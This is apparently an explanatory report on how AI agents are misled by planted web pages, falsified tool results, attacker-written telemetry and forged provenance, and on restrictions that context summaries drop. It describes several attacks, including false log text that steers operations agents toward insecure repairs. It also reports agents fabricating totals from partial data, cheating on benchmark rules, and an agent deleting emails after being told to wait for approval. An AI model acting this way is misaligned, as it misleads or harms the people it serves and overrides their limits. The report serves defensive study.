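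Very short texts had less effect. On questions about cancelling an internet service, when agents retrieved a planted text of about eight words, 15 to 43% of their reports named the invented item. This rose to 50 to 72% with 13 words and 50 to 100% with about 21. Longer texts were not consistently more effective. When the agents read whole Reddit discussions instead of extracts, a planted paragraph made up less than 4% of what they retrieved, but 18 to 31% of all reports still named the item.

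The results also varied by subject. Once an agent had retrieved the text, an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45 to 100% of reports, compared with 0 to 30% for an invented cryptocurrency. The researchers suggest that models are more suspicious of unknown cryptocurrencies. None of the agents retrieved the altered page about weight-loss supplements.

The researchers chose topics where public advice is common and manipulation could be profitable, so these figures don't describe web searches in general. All three agents also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers didn't attack commercial products because that would have meant putting false material on the real web. They found that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports led to public platforms, compared with three of 748 in OpenAI Deep Research's.

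After a draft of the study became public, moderators of online medical supplement forums reported that people were already trying to influence AI answers through those forums. The researchers then ran 460 supplement questions through Co-STORM, and 10% of the reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

Common filters didn't help. One kind flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, but the planted text was more probable than genuine comments, so the filter would have tended to remove the genuine ones. Blocking all eight platforms stopped the attack, but it reduced Co-STORM's sources from 12.5 to 10.2 per question and lowered another model's rating of the reports from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues think the rating misses much of the loss, because it mostly reflects writing quality. Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on the question. Other customers may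 be the best source on how a company handles cancellations, but an agent looking up a supplier's bank details doesn't need anonymous comments.

### A subject with only one page

False pages are easiest to place where they have little competition. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, that he had made up the South Dakota contest the page described and that his website doesn't get much traffic. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he reports that both began telling people he could eat more hot dogs than any other tech journalist.

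Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for this subject, which makes it easy to dominate. Germain's success therefore doesn't mean he could have changed an answer about aspirin, where his page would have competed with thousands of others. But many business questions are more like the one about hot dogs. Only a handful of web pages may mention a small supplier by name, and a fraudster could write one of them.

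### When half the results are false

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, went further and falsified up to half of what an agent retrieved. Their test software, POTEMKIN, intercepts and alters the output of the agent's tools. In one set of tests, five models used ten passages to judge whether claims were true, and the researchers replaced one, three or five of the passages with false ones. They counted how many of the agents' verdicts were wrong, excluding cases where the agent declined to give one.

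With no false passages, 7.9% of the verdicts were wrong. The figure rose to 40.2% with one false passage, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. The first false passage caused most of the increase, so an agent can be misled even when most of the passages it retrieves are accurate.

Writing style also made a difference. When false passages were written in the neutral style of a news agency, 54.8% of verdicts were wrong, compared with 42.4% for formal prose with citations and 36.9% for vague rumours. Earlier research found that authoritative language, quotations and statistics can affect whether a page appears in an AI-generated answer. Both results can be right, because an agent may cite a page without accepting its claim.

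Models may be more likely to misjudge a true statement when it is worded cautiously. The five models tested misjudged 14.5% of true claims written in cautious language, such as "results suggest", compared with 6.8% of those worded confidently. Cautious wording didn't make false claims much easier to detect. The evidence is tentative, since the percentages for individual models imply only about 15 claims in each group, and the difference came entirely from two of the five models. If the pattern holds up, an agent could trust an overconfident blog post more than a carefully worded scientific paper.

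In the other set of tests, the researchers added fake papers to a database of academic citations. The fake papers cited one another in a circle, so an agent could keep following the references without learning anything. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B looked up a fake paper in about 95% of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in 25%. After an agent looked up one fake paper, roughly half or more of its lookups typically went to fake papers. Llama 3 seemed very resistant, at 5.6%, but it used the tools as intended in only eight of 450 runs, and it looked up a fake paper in seven of those eight.

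Zhan and colleagues repeated both tests on newer models. With half the passages false, the newer models gave wrong verdicts 42.5% of the time on average, down from 58.4% for the older group. They still entered the citation traps in an average of 72.7% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of wrong verdicts, 26.3%, but entered 58% of the traps.

The researchers conclude that the two kinds of resistance are separate, and even that having one often makes the other worse. The newer models' scores don't support the second claim, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had both the fewest wrong verdicts and the lowest rates of entering traps. Testing for both is still sensible, because a model can judge claims well and waste much of its time on fake references. A limit on the number of lookups would at least cap the wasted time.

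### Ranking pages by reliability as well as relevance

Since similarity doesn't measure truth, a search system could also take account of where each page comes from. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple way to do this. They multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a reliability weight for its type of source:

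score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

where λ(s) is the weight for source type s. They chose the weights by hand for health information: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

Suppose a forum post has a similarity of 0.90 to the agent's query and a government page has a similarity of 0.70. The post ranks first by similarity alone. If the post has a weight of 0.4 and the government page has a weight of 0.9, the post scores 0.90 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the government page scores 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the government page ranks first.

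With these weights, a loosely related government page can outrank a forum post that answers the exact question. A forum post that matched the query perfectly would score only 0.40, and a government page scores higher than that with any similarity above about 0.44 (0.40 / 0.90).

The researchers tested the method with ten queries on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to be misleading. The share of top-five results that were on the right topic rose from 48% to 72%, but misleading documents still took 14 of the 50 top-five places, down from 16. Results improved for four queries, stayed the same for four and got worse for two. The researchers describe the test as exploratory. It was also easy, because every misleading document had an accurate label that gave it a low weight.

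Reliability weighting works only if each source's type is labelled accurately. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that an attacker who can attach a trusted label to a false document escapes the penalty. A company should therefore have its software set the label from a record of who uploaded the document, and never copy it from the document. Public websites are harder to label, since a newspaper's site may contain both edited articles and readers' comments. Even an accurately labelled source can contain false pages. One editor on Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, and they went undetected for more than a decade.

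The method also works against new or little-known sources that are right. Suppose a small supplier posts a warning on its website that someone is sending false invoices in its name. The website is unknown to the search system, so the warning, with a similarity of 0.95, scores 0.95 × 0.35, or about 0.33. A government page with general advice on invoice fraud might have a similarity of only 0.50 but would score 0.45. If five such pages fill the results, the payments agent won't see the supplier's warning.

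A builder could reserve one or two results for the pages most similar to the query, regardless of source, and label them as unverified. Some planted pages would still get through, so the agent should treat these results only as a reason to check further. The weight given to each type of source should also vary with the question, because no type is reliable on every subject.

For some questions, the company can avoid ranking. The finance team knows which page contains the approved policy on bank details, so the software can fetch that page directly whenever a supplier asks to change its details. The old policy page and anything an outsider has written then cannot outrank it.

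## Records, logs and dashboards

Agents answer many questions by querying a database, opening a log or looking at a dashboard instead of searching documents. They get back a number or a short code in a labelled field, without the hedging or pleading that might make a reader doubt an email. An account number in a supplier table looks the same whether a careful clerk copied it from a signed contract or a hurried one copied it from a forged letter.

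### What a tidy field hides

The supplier's phone number matters in the payments example because the company's policy is to call the number on file before changing any bank details. But the form for new suppliers may require a phone number, so a clerk who didn't have one may have typed in something else. Or a fraudster may have written a month ago to change the phone number, which seemed harmless at the time. Someone in finance could then follow the policy exactly and end up talking to the fraudster.

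A "last updated" date can also make old information look recently confirmed, because many databases change that date when someone edits any field. If a clerk corrected the postcode on 2 October, the record may show that date even though nobody has confirmed the account number for six years.

Field names can be as ambiguous as the dashboard's "Verified" label. "Paid" could mean that the money reached the supplier, that the bank accepted the instruction, or only that the company's software sent it.

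In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star examined classification systems such as the one doctors use to record causes of death. They argued that categories reflect people's decisions about which differences matter, and that these decisions become hard to see once the categories are in everyday use. Lisa Gitelman made a related point in the title of a collection she edited, *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013).

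A builder can make some of these decisions visible again by sending the agent the provenance of each important value. For the account number, that means who entered it, what they copied it from and when someone last confirmed it.

### A dashboard that shows 99.2%

Suppose a company attempts 10,000 supplier payments in a month. Its software logs 8,500 of them, and 8,432 of the logged payments succeed. The dashboard shows a success rate of 8,432 / 8,500, or 99.2%.

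The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out 1,500 payments. If all of those failed, the true success rate is 8,432 / 10,000, or 84.3%. If they all succeeded, it is 9,932 / 10,000, or 99.3%. In general, with A attempts, L logged payments and S logged successes, the true rate lies between

S / A and (S + A − L) / A

The gap between the two limits is the share of payments the software didn't log, here 15 percentage points. The dashboard's figure is almost at the top of the range.

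There may be good reason to expect a figure lower in the range. If the software writes a log entry only when the bank replies, a payment that times out leaves no entry. The log would then omit many of the failures the dashboard is supposed to count.

The agent can't learn this from the dashboard, which doesn't show the total of 10,000. It needs a count from another source, such as the list of payment instructions that the finance system issued. Someone could then pick 50 of the 1,500 unlogged payments at random and check them against the bank statement. If 10 of the 50 had failed, the best estimate would be 300 failures among the 1,500 and an overall success rate of 96.3%. With such a small sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 94% to 98%.

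An average can also hide a problem among the payments that the software did log. If 60 of the 68 logged failures were among 120 payments to one foreign bank, half of the payments to that bank failed, while 99.9% of the others succeeded. This would be a serious problem for a supplier who uses that bank, but it would barely change the average on the dashboard.

How much this matters depends on what the agent is about to do. If the finance team wants to know whether it can stop checking payments by hand, relying on the 99.2% could leave hundreds of failures unnoticed. If the team asks the agent to resend whatever failed, the opposite mistake is worse: an agent that treats every unlogged payment as a failure could pay many suppliers twice. Before doing either, it should ask:

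- What counts as an attempt, and what counts as a success?
- How many attempts does a system other than the log show?
- What kinds of event would leave no log entry?
- What period does the figure cover, and when did the dashboard last refresh?
- Does the rate differ much between banks, countries or types of payment?

The builder can answer most of these questions once, in the dashboard tool's description. If the agent still doesn't know how many payments are missing, it should report 99.2% as the success rate for logged payments only.

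### An empty result and a failed query

Before the payments agent pays an invoice, it should check whether the company has already paid it. If the agent searches the payments database and gets back an empty list, that result could have several explanations.

| What happened | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|
| The query searched every payment and found no match | The company has no record of paying this invoice |
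| The query covered only this year's payments | The company has no record of paying it this year |
| The agent searched for "INV-0412", but the database stores the number as "412" | Nothing |
| The database hides rows that the agent has no permission to read | Nothing |
| The database timed out, and the tool returned an empty list instead of an error | Nothing |

In every case but the first, the company may have already paid the invoice, and an agent that treats the empty list as proof that it hasn't may pay it again.

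The same problem affects telemetry, the data that computer systems automatically record about their own operation. He and Yu (2026) point out in *Agent-Native Telemetry* that an agent reading ordinary logs can't tell whether an absence of errors means that a system is healthy or that nothing was monitoring it. In their system, software checks the stored records and labels their coverage "complete", "truncated", "tampered" or "gap" before the agent reads them. Even "complete" refers only to events that the system was set up to record. Signed records can reveal later tampering but not events that were never recorded.

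A simpler version would suit the payments database. The tool could report whether the query finished, which dates it covered and how many rows it found, and return an error if the query fails. The agent could also search for an invoice the company definitely paid last week. If that search also finds nothing, the problem is probably with the query or the database.

### Tools that return only part of the data

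Incomplete data can be harder to notice than an empty list. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) compared how agents respond to incomplete data and to more obvious faults in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They built a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server, and wrote 30 tasks, each with a known answer and an alternative route an agent could take if a tool failed. The agents used Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

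The researchers sorted the final answers into correct answers, honest failures (such as reporting that the data was unavailable) and fabrications. A fabrication was any wrong or unsupported answer that the agent stated as fact, whatever the cause. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a revenue table. The agent added them up and reported 32,000 as the total "across all rows", when the correct total was 48,750.

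Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, 45.6% of answers were correct, 37.1% were honest failures and 17.3% were fabrications. The table compares five of the nine faults.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data, no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
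| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |

The 38.3% is probably an underestimate, because in 84 of the 307 runs with the incomplete-data fault, the tool's output contained nothing the fault could change.

Fabrication rates also varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 5.5% of all faulted runs, compared with 19 to 26% for the other three models. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, since it explained about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model explained about 4%. Both figures are small, so neither factor is enough to predict what will happen in a particular run.

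A further experiment on 27 of the tasks varied only what the tool returned at the same point of failure. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal. They also answered correctly more often after a refusal (60.5%) than after partial data (42.0%). A tool that can detect an incomplete result may therefore do less harm by returning an error than by returning the partial data.

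Agents seldom questioned incomplete or garbled data. In 554 of the 609 runs with such data, they repeated the query at most once. The other 55 runs were too few to show whether repeating it more often helps, and in this test the same fault would have affected the repeated queries too.

The researchers also tested a monitor in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 watched the agent's steps after an error appeared. Ordinary code checked whether the figures in the final answer occurred in any tool result and recalculated simple totals. This raised correct answers to 56.3% and cut fabrications to 10.8%. With incomplete data, however, fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because the missing rows produced no error to trigger the monitor and the agent's total matched the rows it had received.

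Telling agents never to make up a value had a similar weakness. It reduced the fabrication rate to 13.7% overall, but with incomplete data the rate was 40%, about the same as without the instruction. An agent that hasn't noticed the missing rows has no reason to think the instruction applies.

A row count from the database would reveal missing records more directly. If the database holds 240 unpaid invoices and the tool returned 100, the agent can see that its total is incomplete.

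Report forms can also encourage a model to fill in values it has no evidence for. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) warn that a model with ten fields to complete and evidence for only six will produce ten plausible values. Their own system investigates break-ins to cloud storage, and its report-writing prompt contains only the fields that the agent observed. They traced every statement in its reports on ten test incidents to evidence, but they scored the reports themselves and did not compare the system with any other. The payments team could at least let the agent enter "not found" in any field of its reports.

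### Outsiders write part of the log

Some of the text in a system's log comes from outsiders, even though the log looks like the system's own account of what happened. When someone requests a file from a cloud storage service, the provider records the time and the credentials used. It also records the requested file name and a browser description, both of which come from the requester's software. Manivannan and Alharthi point out that providers copy these two values word for word, so a person who expects an AI agent to read the log can choose values aimed at the agent.

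Bank statements have the same weakness. The bank determines the date and amount of each payment, but the payer writes the reference line. A fraudster could send the company one penny with a reference claiming that a supplier has a new account. The payments agent would then find the claim in one of the company's most reliable records. A source inventory should therefore list the reference line separately from the amount.

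### Operations agents and false telemetry

Many companies use agents to diagnose and repair failing computer systems, a practice called AIOps (AI for IT operations). *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an outsider could mislead these agents through the telemetry they read. Earlier research on the agents had generally assumed that telemetry was trustworthy.

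The simulated attacker could use only the public parts of an application. The attacker made requests that failed, which put text into the system's error records. The text contained a plausible but false explanation for the errors and a recommended repair that would make the system less secure, such as going back to an old version of a program with known flaws.

The researchers used three test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. They combined these with two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs, and ran each of the 36 combinations five times. An attack succeeded if the agent proposed or carried out the attacker's repair. Another model judged the results, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 cases they checked by hand.

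On average, the attack succeeded 90% of the time. The rate was 97% for the social network and 82% for the hotel service, where outsiders could influence only the web addresses in the traces, and putting their text in an address distorted it. GPT-4.1 resisted somewhat better than GPT-4o. Both models are now old, so the results don't show how often a current agent would be misled.

The false explanations worked much better than commands. Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten standard prompt injections on the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack, and none succeeded. The agent recognised the text as malicious in about half of those runs. This supports Schlichtkrull's argument that defences against planted commands don't protect an agent from planted claims.

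Agents often added accurate details to the false explanation. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker had never mentioned, and included it in its diagnosis. A human reviewer who checked the version would find it correct, and might then trust the rest of the diagnosis more.

The researchers' defence, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it. During set-up, the software submits a unique marker through every public entry point it can find, then searches the telemetry for the marker to identify which fields outsiders can write to. While the agent runs, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused 50 errors. Engineers can read the original text.

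The researchers repeated the original attacks with this defence in place, and none succeeded. They also report that it didn't impair the agents' normal work. The defence depends on finding every entry point during set-up, and may fail on text with no regular structure. It also leaves the number of errors unchanged, so an outsider can still cause enough of them to set off an alarm.

The defence suits error logs because outsiders' text seldom helps to explain a fault. A payments agent can't discard that text so freely, since it needs the invoice number the supplier wrote. But software could extract that number, check its format and withhold the rest of the line from the agent.

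### Comparing metrics, traces and logs

Telemetry comes in three main forms. Logs are text records of single events, metrics are measurements over time, such as the number of requests per minute, and traces follow one request through all the programs that handle it. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, propose checking whether the three agree:

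Consistent = 1{d(φₘ, φₜ, φₗ) ≤ δ}

Here φₘ, φₜ and φₗ are summaries of the metrics, traces and logs, and d measures how far they disagree. The result is 1 if d is at most a limit, δ, and 0 otherwise. Engineers set δ using data they know to be clean.

For the payments system, each summary could be the failure rate over the past hour. Suppose the metrics give 1%, the traces give 1.5% and the logs give 8%. The largest difference between any two, d, is 7 percentage points. If the limit is 2 points, the result is 0, and the agent should get further confirmation or hand the decision to a person before it changes anything.

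A result of 1 doesn't prove the figures are right. Bilal and colleagues note that sensors with related faults can agree and still be wrong. If one program produces all three kinds of telemetry and records nothing when a payment times out, all three will omit those failures. In the dashboard example, they could all show a success rate of 99.2%. The bank's statement would be a better comparison because a different organisation produces it.

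Comparing failure rates probably wouldn't have stopped the attack on operations agents either. The attacker's failed requests did raise the number of errors, so the increase could appear in both logs and metrics. Only the explanation for the errors was false. An agent would need to test that explanation before accepting a repair, for example by checking whether the server's settings conflict in the way described in the log entry.

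### Official-looking documents and forged origins

The kind of document a claim appears in may also affect whether a model accepts it. A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested 20 language models with false medical information. Mistakes in realistic hospital discharge notes misled them more often than mistakes in social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026).

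The format may not have caused the difference, because the claims also differed. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the researchers inserted one false recommendation into each real discharge note but took the social media misinformation from actual online discussions. The false recommendations may have been more believable than the popular health myths.

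The payments team can isolate the effect of format by putting the same false account number, with the same information about who sent it, in an informal email, a formal letter and an exported supplier record. If the agent accepts the number more often in one format, the format is affecting its decision.

Forgers can also fake information about where a document came from. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study that replayed past agent runs through a simple provenance check. Adding one line of text defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The solution was to have software link each tool result to the request that produced it and ignore any claim about origin in the returned text.

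A forged invoice with the line "Source: approved supplier database" would then still count as an email attachment.

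## Model-written summaries and stored memory

A careful reader can often tell from the wording of an email or log entry how far to trust it. This is harder when a model has rewritten the text before the agent sees it. The rewrite is usually shorter and easier to read, but it may leave out the wording the reader would have relied on.

### Where agents meet model-written text

Many search tools use a model to summarize each web page for the agent. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that records what medical researchers achieved after receiving career grants. A large model plans the searches and writes the record. A smaller, cheaper model reads the web pages and returns only the information specified in the large model's request.

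Sub-agents do similar work on bigger jobs, such as reading years of letters from a supplier. Yang and colleagues' agents accepted about 40% of the false claims in such reports. After compaction, an agent also relies on a model's summary of its own earlier work. Many agents save notes for later sessions too, and according to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, this kind of memory includes preferences, summaries and learned ways of working.

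Digests save money and keep the context short. They also offer some protection, because an instruction hidden in a web page reaches only the small model, which can't plan or write anything. But a false claim gets through more easily, since the small model is meant to pass on what pages contain.

### How a claim loses its speaker

Suppose the email about the supplier's new account contains the sentence "We have moved banks, so please use the account below." A faithful report would read, "Someone claiming to represent the supplier wrote in an email that the supplier has moved banks. Nobody has confirmed this."

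Suppose a sub-agent reads an email that appears to come from a supplier and says the supplier's bank details have changed. The sub-agent might shorten this to "The supplier says its bank details changed," which omits the possibility that somebody else wrote the email. When the agent later compacts its context, the summary might contain only "The bank details changed." This omits the speaker as well, so a claim now looks like a fact. Neither summary contains an invented detail, but an agent that reads the last one has little reason to telephone the supplier.

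Summaries can also hide a disagreement between sources. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives the example of a drug recall. In one document, the company blamed an impurity on an outside solvent supplier, but in another, US Food and Drug Administration investigators traced it to the company's own plant in Ohio. A model's summary described the impurity as "linked to a third-party solvent supplier" and left out the investigators' finding. A reader of that summary would accept the company's explanation without knowing that anyone disputed it.

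The remedy proposed there is to break documents into separate claims, link each claim to the exact words that support it, and mark claims that contradict each other. The payments team could ask its sub-agent for a similar list, giving each claim, who made it, the date and a link to the message.

### A risk the model can quote but doesn't use

Even when a fact stays in the context, it may not affect the agent's decision. Liu and Liu (2026) tested this in *Reading Is Not Using*, an August draft they call very preliminary, using the annual reports of 12 US companies. For each company, they wrote one paragraph about a financial risk, such as a loan condition the company was close to breaking. They also wrote five neutral paragraphs of the same length to replace it.

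The model read a short version of the company's report and chose between buying, holding and selling its shares. The researchers read off the probability it gave to selling, and defined the influence of the risk paragraph as

Use(ℓ) = Decision(T, ℓ) − ⅕ Σ Decision(Nₘ, ℓ)

where ℓ is the length of the text, T is the version with the risk paragraph, and N₁ to N₅ are the versions with neutral paragraphs. In an invented example, the model gives selling a probability of 41% with the risk paragraph and 37, 38, 38, 38 and 39% with the neutral ones. The neutral average is 38%, so the influence is 3 percentage points.

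The researchers then lengthened the text from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens by adding unrelated accounting and legal prose. The information about the company didn't change, so a careful reader had no reason to give the risk more or less weight. The table shows the influence in percentage points. The commercial model qwen3.8-max doesn't expose its probabilities, so the researchers asked it for the chance that the company would default within a year.

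| Model | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | +3.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.6 | +0.9 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | +4.7 | +1.8 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +10.5 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +3.4 |
| qwen3.8-max | +6.1 | +3.8 | +4.6 | +3.2 |

Inserting any paragraph can change a model's answer slightly, so Liu and Liu also inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs per company to measure this noise. For Qwen3.5-9B-Base, their main model, the risk paragraph influenced the answer no more than the noise did at lengths of 32,000 tokens and above. Yet when they asked the model directly what the report contained about the risk, it answered correctly for all 12 companies at every length.

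The severity of a risk also lost most of its effect. The researchers wrote seven versions of each risk, from nearly harmless to near default. At 2,000 tokens, the average probability of selling differed by 23 percentage points between the mildest and worst versions. At 128,000 tokens, the difference was only 4 points, although the model still ranked pairs of risks correctly 79% of the time, down from 93%.

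The evidence is weaker for stronger models. The decline for qwen3.8-max could be due to chance, and the 27B model still responded to the risk at 128,000 tokens. The main model is also a base model, meaning it lacks the further training that turns a model into an assistant, and companies rarely deploy base models. In long texts, the risk paragraph had an odd effect on the assistant version of the same model, making it less likely to sell when the filler came before the company's report and more likely when the filler came after. Retrieval also wasn't accurate in every model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap commercial model, found the risk for all 12 companies at 2,000 tokens but for only seven at 128,000.

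Liu and Liu repeated the experiment with 20 real filings, removing a risk that the company had disclosed. In a short excerpt, the disclosure raised the 27B model's probability of selling by 3.7 points, though the margin of error just included zero. In the complete filing, the disclosure made no difference, even though the model could still report the risk in all 20 cases.

A likely explanation is that the fact competes with everything else the model has read. Moving the risk paragraph close to the question didn't help in long texts, so distance alone isn't the cause. The main model keeps a compressed internal record of earlier text and can also look back at the text itself. In documents of 2,000 tokens, the researchers replaced that record with one from a version without the risk. About 65% of the paragraph's influence disappeared, even though the model could still look back at the paragraph.

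### What summarising did, and what restored the influence

Liu and Liu then changed what the main model read just before deciding. The influence is again in percentage points.

| What the model read before deciding | 2,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The filing alone | +3.2 | +0.4 |
| Its own notes on each part, instead of the filing | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| The filing, then an exact copy of the risk paragraph | +0.2 | +1.3 |
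| The filing, then its own answer to a question about the risk | +12.6 | +8.5 |

Generic notes removed the influence even from the shortest filing, which fit in a single part. The risk was missing from the notes in all 24 cases at 2,000 tokens and in 21 of 24 at 128,000. The model had listed revenue, expenses and cash from the start of each part until it reached the notes' length limit, and many notes stopped mid-sentence. A higher limit might have preserved some of the risks, so the result applies to short, general-purpose notes and not to every kind of summary.

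The successful method first asked the model a specific question, such as what the filing contained about a particular loan condition, including amounts and current status. The model's answer then came right before the investment question, with the filing still in the context. On complete real filings with an inserted risk paragraph, this raised the paragraph's influence from about zero to 4.3 points. Turning on qwen3.8-max's extended reasoning instead did not restore the influence at 128,000 tokens, and reduced it at 2,000.

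But a restatement may give a risk too much weight. At 2,000 tokens, it made the risk count about four times as much as when the model only read the filing. Nobody knows which weight is right, and a reminder about one risk could lead the model to neglect others. Somebody also has to know which question to ask. This is easy for the payments agent, because the same few questions arise whenever a supplier asks to change its bank details. Before the agent acts, the software could require it to state who asked for the change, whether anyone has called the number on file, and whether the supplier has ever warned us about fraud.

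### Using the influence measure on an agent

A builder can measure influence without access to a model's probabilities. The payments team could take a long correspondence with a supplier and insert a warning from the supplier that somebody is sending false invoices in its name. It would also prepare five versions that replace the warning with a harmless message of the same length, such as a note about holiday opening hours. It would then run the agent many times on each version and count how often the agent holds the payment.

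Suppose the agent holds the payment in 62% of runs with the warning and in an average of 12% without it. The warning's influence is 50 percentage points. If the team repeats the test with ten times as much correspondence and gets 15% and 12%, the influence has fallen to 3 points.

The team should ask the agent whether the supplier has ever warned about fraud, but in runs separate from the payment runs, because the question would remind the agent of the warning. If the agent can't answer, it has a search or summary problem. If it answers correctly but still pays in the payment runs, better search won't help, and the team should try putting the warning next to the payment decision.

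### Whether models favour text that models wrote

An agent that reads both original documents and model-written summaries might trust one kind more than the other. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave models two conflicting passages, one written by a model and one retrieved by a search system. Models including GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to follow the model-written passage, even when it was wrong. But the model-written passages resembled the question more closely, and the search system had cut its passages into incomplete pieces. The models may have been responding to these differences in relevance and completeness rather than to who wrote the passages.

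Labels can have the opposite effect. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, found that models judged literary passages more favourably when a label credited a human. The experiment tested literary style, so the result may not carry over to factual reports. The two findings are compatible, since a model could prefer the way models write when it doesn't know the author and still favour text labelled as human-written.

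Liu and Liu found that restating a risk in the model's own words had no advantage. They compared the model's answer with one a researcher wrote in the same structured form, this time with the filler after the filing. At 128,000 tokens, the model's answer had an influence of 5.5 points and the researcher's had 5.6. An answer from a different, less capable model had only 1.3, probably in part because that model extracted the facts less accurately. The content and form of a digest therefore seem to matter more than who wrote it. Swapping the labels "clerk" and "model" on a report, as in the tests of source names, would show whether the label affects a particular agent.

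### What compaction drops

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to suggest what to delete from her inbox. She told it not to act until she approved. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she explained that this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction." The agent started clearing out old emails.

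That explanation is Yue's own, and the cause isn't certain. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her and describes the deletions only as attempted. Yue had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she wondered whether she had missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she sent several new messages telling it to stop.

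The case led to a controlled experiment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and the restriction "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, it received a scripted message to continue, which didn't approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the restriction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

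The researchers then tested many kinds of restrictions in conversations, tool use and research tasks. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them. Emphasising a restriction, repeating it or stating it late in the conversation helped somewhat. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were small or open-weight, but GPT-5.4-mini was also unreliable. Its summaries kept between 6.7% and 98% of the restrictions, depending on the setting.

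Newer and larger models are better at keeping rules in their summaries, but not reliably enough to depend on. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, yet on average about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and almost two after the tenth. Each summary draws on the one before it, so a lost rule rarely returns. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

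Agents sometimes did cheat in these runs, but they began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of what users had asked for. This figure is much higher than Wang and colleagues', partly because it counts descriptions of the product, which summaries seldom lose. The table shows how the losses differed.

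| What the user specified | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| Features to build | 6.2% |
| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
| What it should leave alone | 36.8% |

The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, so it may leave out restrictions, which an agent can continue without. A coding agent can also recover a forgotten feature by reading the files it has written, but an instruction like "don't touch the login page" may exist only in the conversation. Restrictions lost this way are therefore easy to miss in testing. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, task scores hardly changed when the software compacted the context much earlier and more often.

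### What to carry over word for word

A builder should have ordinary software copy some text into each new context, so that no model gets the chance to rephrase it. For the payments agent, this would include:

- restrictions, such as "don't change bank details without a call to the number on file";
- approvals, with the name of the person, the time and exactly what they approved;
- account numbers, invoice numbers, amounts and dates;
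- unconfirmed claims, with the speaker and the words "not confirmed".

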